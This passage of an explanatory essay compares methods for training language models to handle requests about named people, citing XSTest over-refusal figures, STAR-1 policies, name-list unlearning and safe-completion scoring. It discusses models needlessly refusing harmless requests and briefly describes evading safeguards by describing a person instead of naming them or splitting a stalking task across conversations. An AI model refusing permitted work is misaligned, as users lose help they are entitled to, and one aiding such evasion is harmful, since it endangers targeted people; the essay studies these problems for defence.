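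Adding as many as 915 of these lookalikes to the training data raised the average rate at which two models answered XSTest's prompts from 68.9% to 78.1%, with a partial refusal counting as half an answer. But the share of harmful prompts that received safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. If 2% of requests were malicious, as in the earlier example, and these changes carried over to ordinary use, a model would answer about 120 more innocent requests for each additional unsafe answer. That might be worthwhile if the unsafe answers were insults, but not if they helped someone commit murder.

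The instructions for writing the lookalikes may also cause a problem. In two of the five sample rewrites, the harmful original involves doing something to "someone", and the harmless version doesn't mention a person. For example, spying on someone's private messages becomes monitoring a web application's traffic. A model trained on many such pairs might learn to treat the mention of a person as what makes a request harmful. The virus example is better because the boss appears in both versions.

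### Written policies with reasoning

Developers can also train a model to consult written rules before it answers. For STAR-1, Wang and colleagues did this in several steps:

1. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, leaving about 41,000.
2. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as harassment, violence and privacy, and the researchers wrote a policy for each category.
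3. DeepSeek-R1 received each request with the relevant policy, reasoned about how the policy applied, and wrote an answer.
4. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples received full marks on all three, and the researchers chose 1,000 of them to keep a balance of categories and sources.

They trained five small reasoning models on these examples. The average rate of safe responses rose from 54% to 94%, while scores on tests of general reasoning fell by only 1.1 points. Removing the written reasoning from the training examples lowered the safety rate of the three smallest models from 93% to 74%. But three non-reasoning models did slightly better when trained without the reasoning (97% compared with 93%). These safety rates don't penalise needless refusals.

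Some of the rules concern particular people. Under the privacy policy, the model must refuse a request such as "Find the address of [person]". When a request involves personal data, it should give only public information that doesn't identify anyone, or refuse if unsure. Under the harassment policy, it can ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. In a sample training example, a user wants to find out where witnesses live or work to threaten them. The model refuses, reasoning that the user has clearly stated an intention to harass people. The witnesses aren't named, so the model learns from this example to respond to a stated purpose.

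The address rule is cruder because it doesn't distinguish a private person from a politician with a famous official residence, or a stalker from someone who has to deliver court papers. A better policy would have the model consider what the user has revealed about their purpose, what a malicious user could do with the answer, and how many people it could hurt. The policy could also require equal weight for identified and statistical victims. Writing these priorities in advance would follow Ritov and Garcia's advice on medical care, since the people writing the rules would not be looking at any particular name.

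Even a well-worded policy of this kind could fail, because a model might learn to write the right reasoning while still reacting to the name. Testers could check for this by comparing the model's decisions, as well as its explanations, on matched prompts with and without the name. The policy's examples would also have to include harmless requests with names, because a model that practises the rules only on harmful requests has little chance to learn when they don't apply.

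### Refusals tied to particular people

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tried a much more literal approach, teaching a model a list of people it should not discuss. They wanted to help people use their right under European law to have personal information forgotten, without retraining the model from scratch.

They split the 466 people Llama 3 had learned the most about into a protected tenth, whom it should refuse to discuss, and nine-tenths whom it should keep discussing. For protected people, they replaced the correct answers in the training data with refusals that included the person's name. They also swapped names between questions. For example, they changed a question about the poet Robert Burns's nationality to ask about the comedian Darrell Hammond, who was protected, and made the new answer a refusal. When they swapped in the name of an unprotected person, they used the model's original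 answer. This trained the model to answer or refuse based on the name alone.

Liu and colleagues measured how far the model's accuracy fell for the protected people and how much of it remained for everyone else. One version of the method scored 93.69 out of 100 for protecting these people but only 67.82 for continuing to answer about others, which means the model lost almost a third of its accuracy on everyone else. Another version's two scores were only about five points apart. Earlier methods that taught the model to say "I don't know" sometimes protected these people better, but damaged its answers about others more.

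This approach has problems as a general safeguard, because it makes the model refuse harmless questions about a listed person, such as their nationality, and doesn't protect anyone who isn't on the list. It could also block questions about other people with the same name, and a user might avoid the name altogether by describing the person instead. The method targets facts already stored in the model, so it would not necessarily stop a user from supplying their own facts about Helen Marsh and asking for a cruel message. A list might still help a few people at unusual risk, such as someone whose stalker keeps using chatbots to look for them. But someone would have to keep the list secure, because it would be valuable to stalkers.

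### Limiting what an answer contains

A model can leave out the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest, instead of complying fully or refusing. Wang and colleagues allow for this in their harassment policy. For example, if a user wants to discuss hate speech academically, the model can give historical context without repeating the hateful language.

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which multiplies an answer's helpfulness score by its safety score, rewards this kind of partial help. Suppose a user wants a letter that will frighten Helen Marsh into turning her music down. The scores below are invented.

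| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threatening letter | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A firm complaint without threats | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The model would learn to write the complaint. Helen's name would make no difference here, because the threatening letter would be just as unsafe without it. But it would matter if the user wanted to know where she lived. A general explanation of property records might receive a high safety score, while an answer that included her address would receive a very low one.

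This is probably the best default of the four methods, because it needs fewer guesses about the user's intentions and still gives innocent users something useful. But the evidence for it is incomplete. Wang and colleagues' instructions let DeepSeek-R1 refuse, comply or give a limited answer, but their main tests measured only whether responses were safe, so the results can't show how well the limited answers worked. They also didn't test whether names made a difference.

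Partial help is also wrong in some cases. If a user says they want to kill their sister, the model shouldn't look for a safer way to help them make a knife. The scoring system could also have its own biases, such as treating an insult as more dangerous when it targets a famous person.

The hardest misuse to prevent is a harmful task spread over several requests. A user might ask where Helen works, then when the building closes, then which bus she probably takes home. Each answer could seem safe by itself, but with all three a stalker would know where to wait. A developer would therefore have to score each answer in the context of the whole conversation, including what the model has already revealed about the same person. Even that would not catch a user who starts a new conversation for each question, unless the developer can link the conversations.
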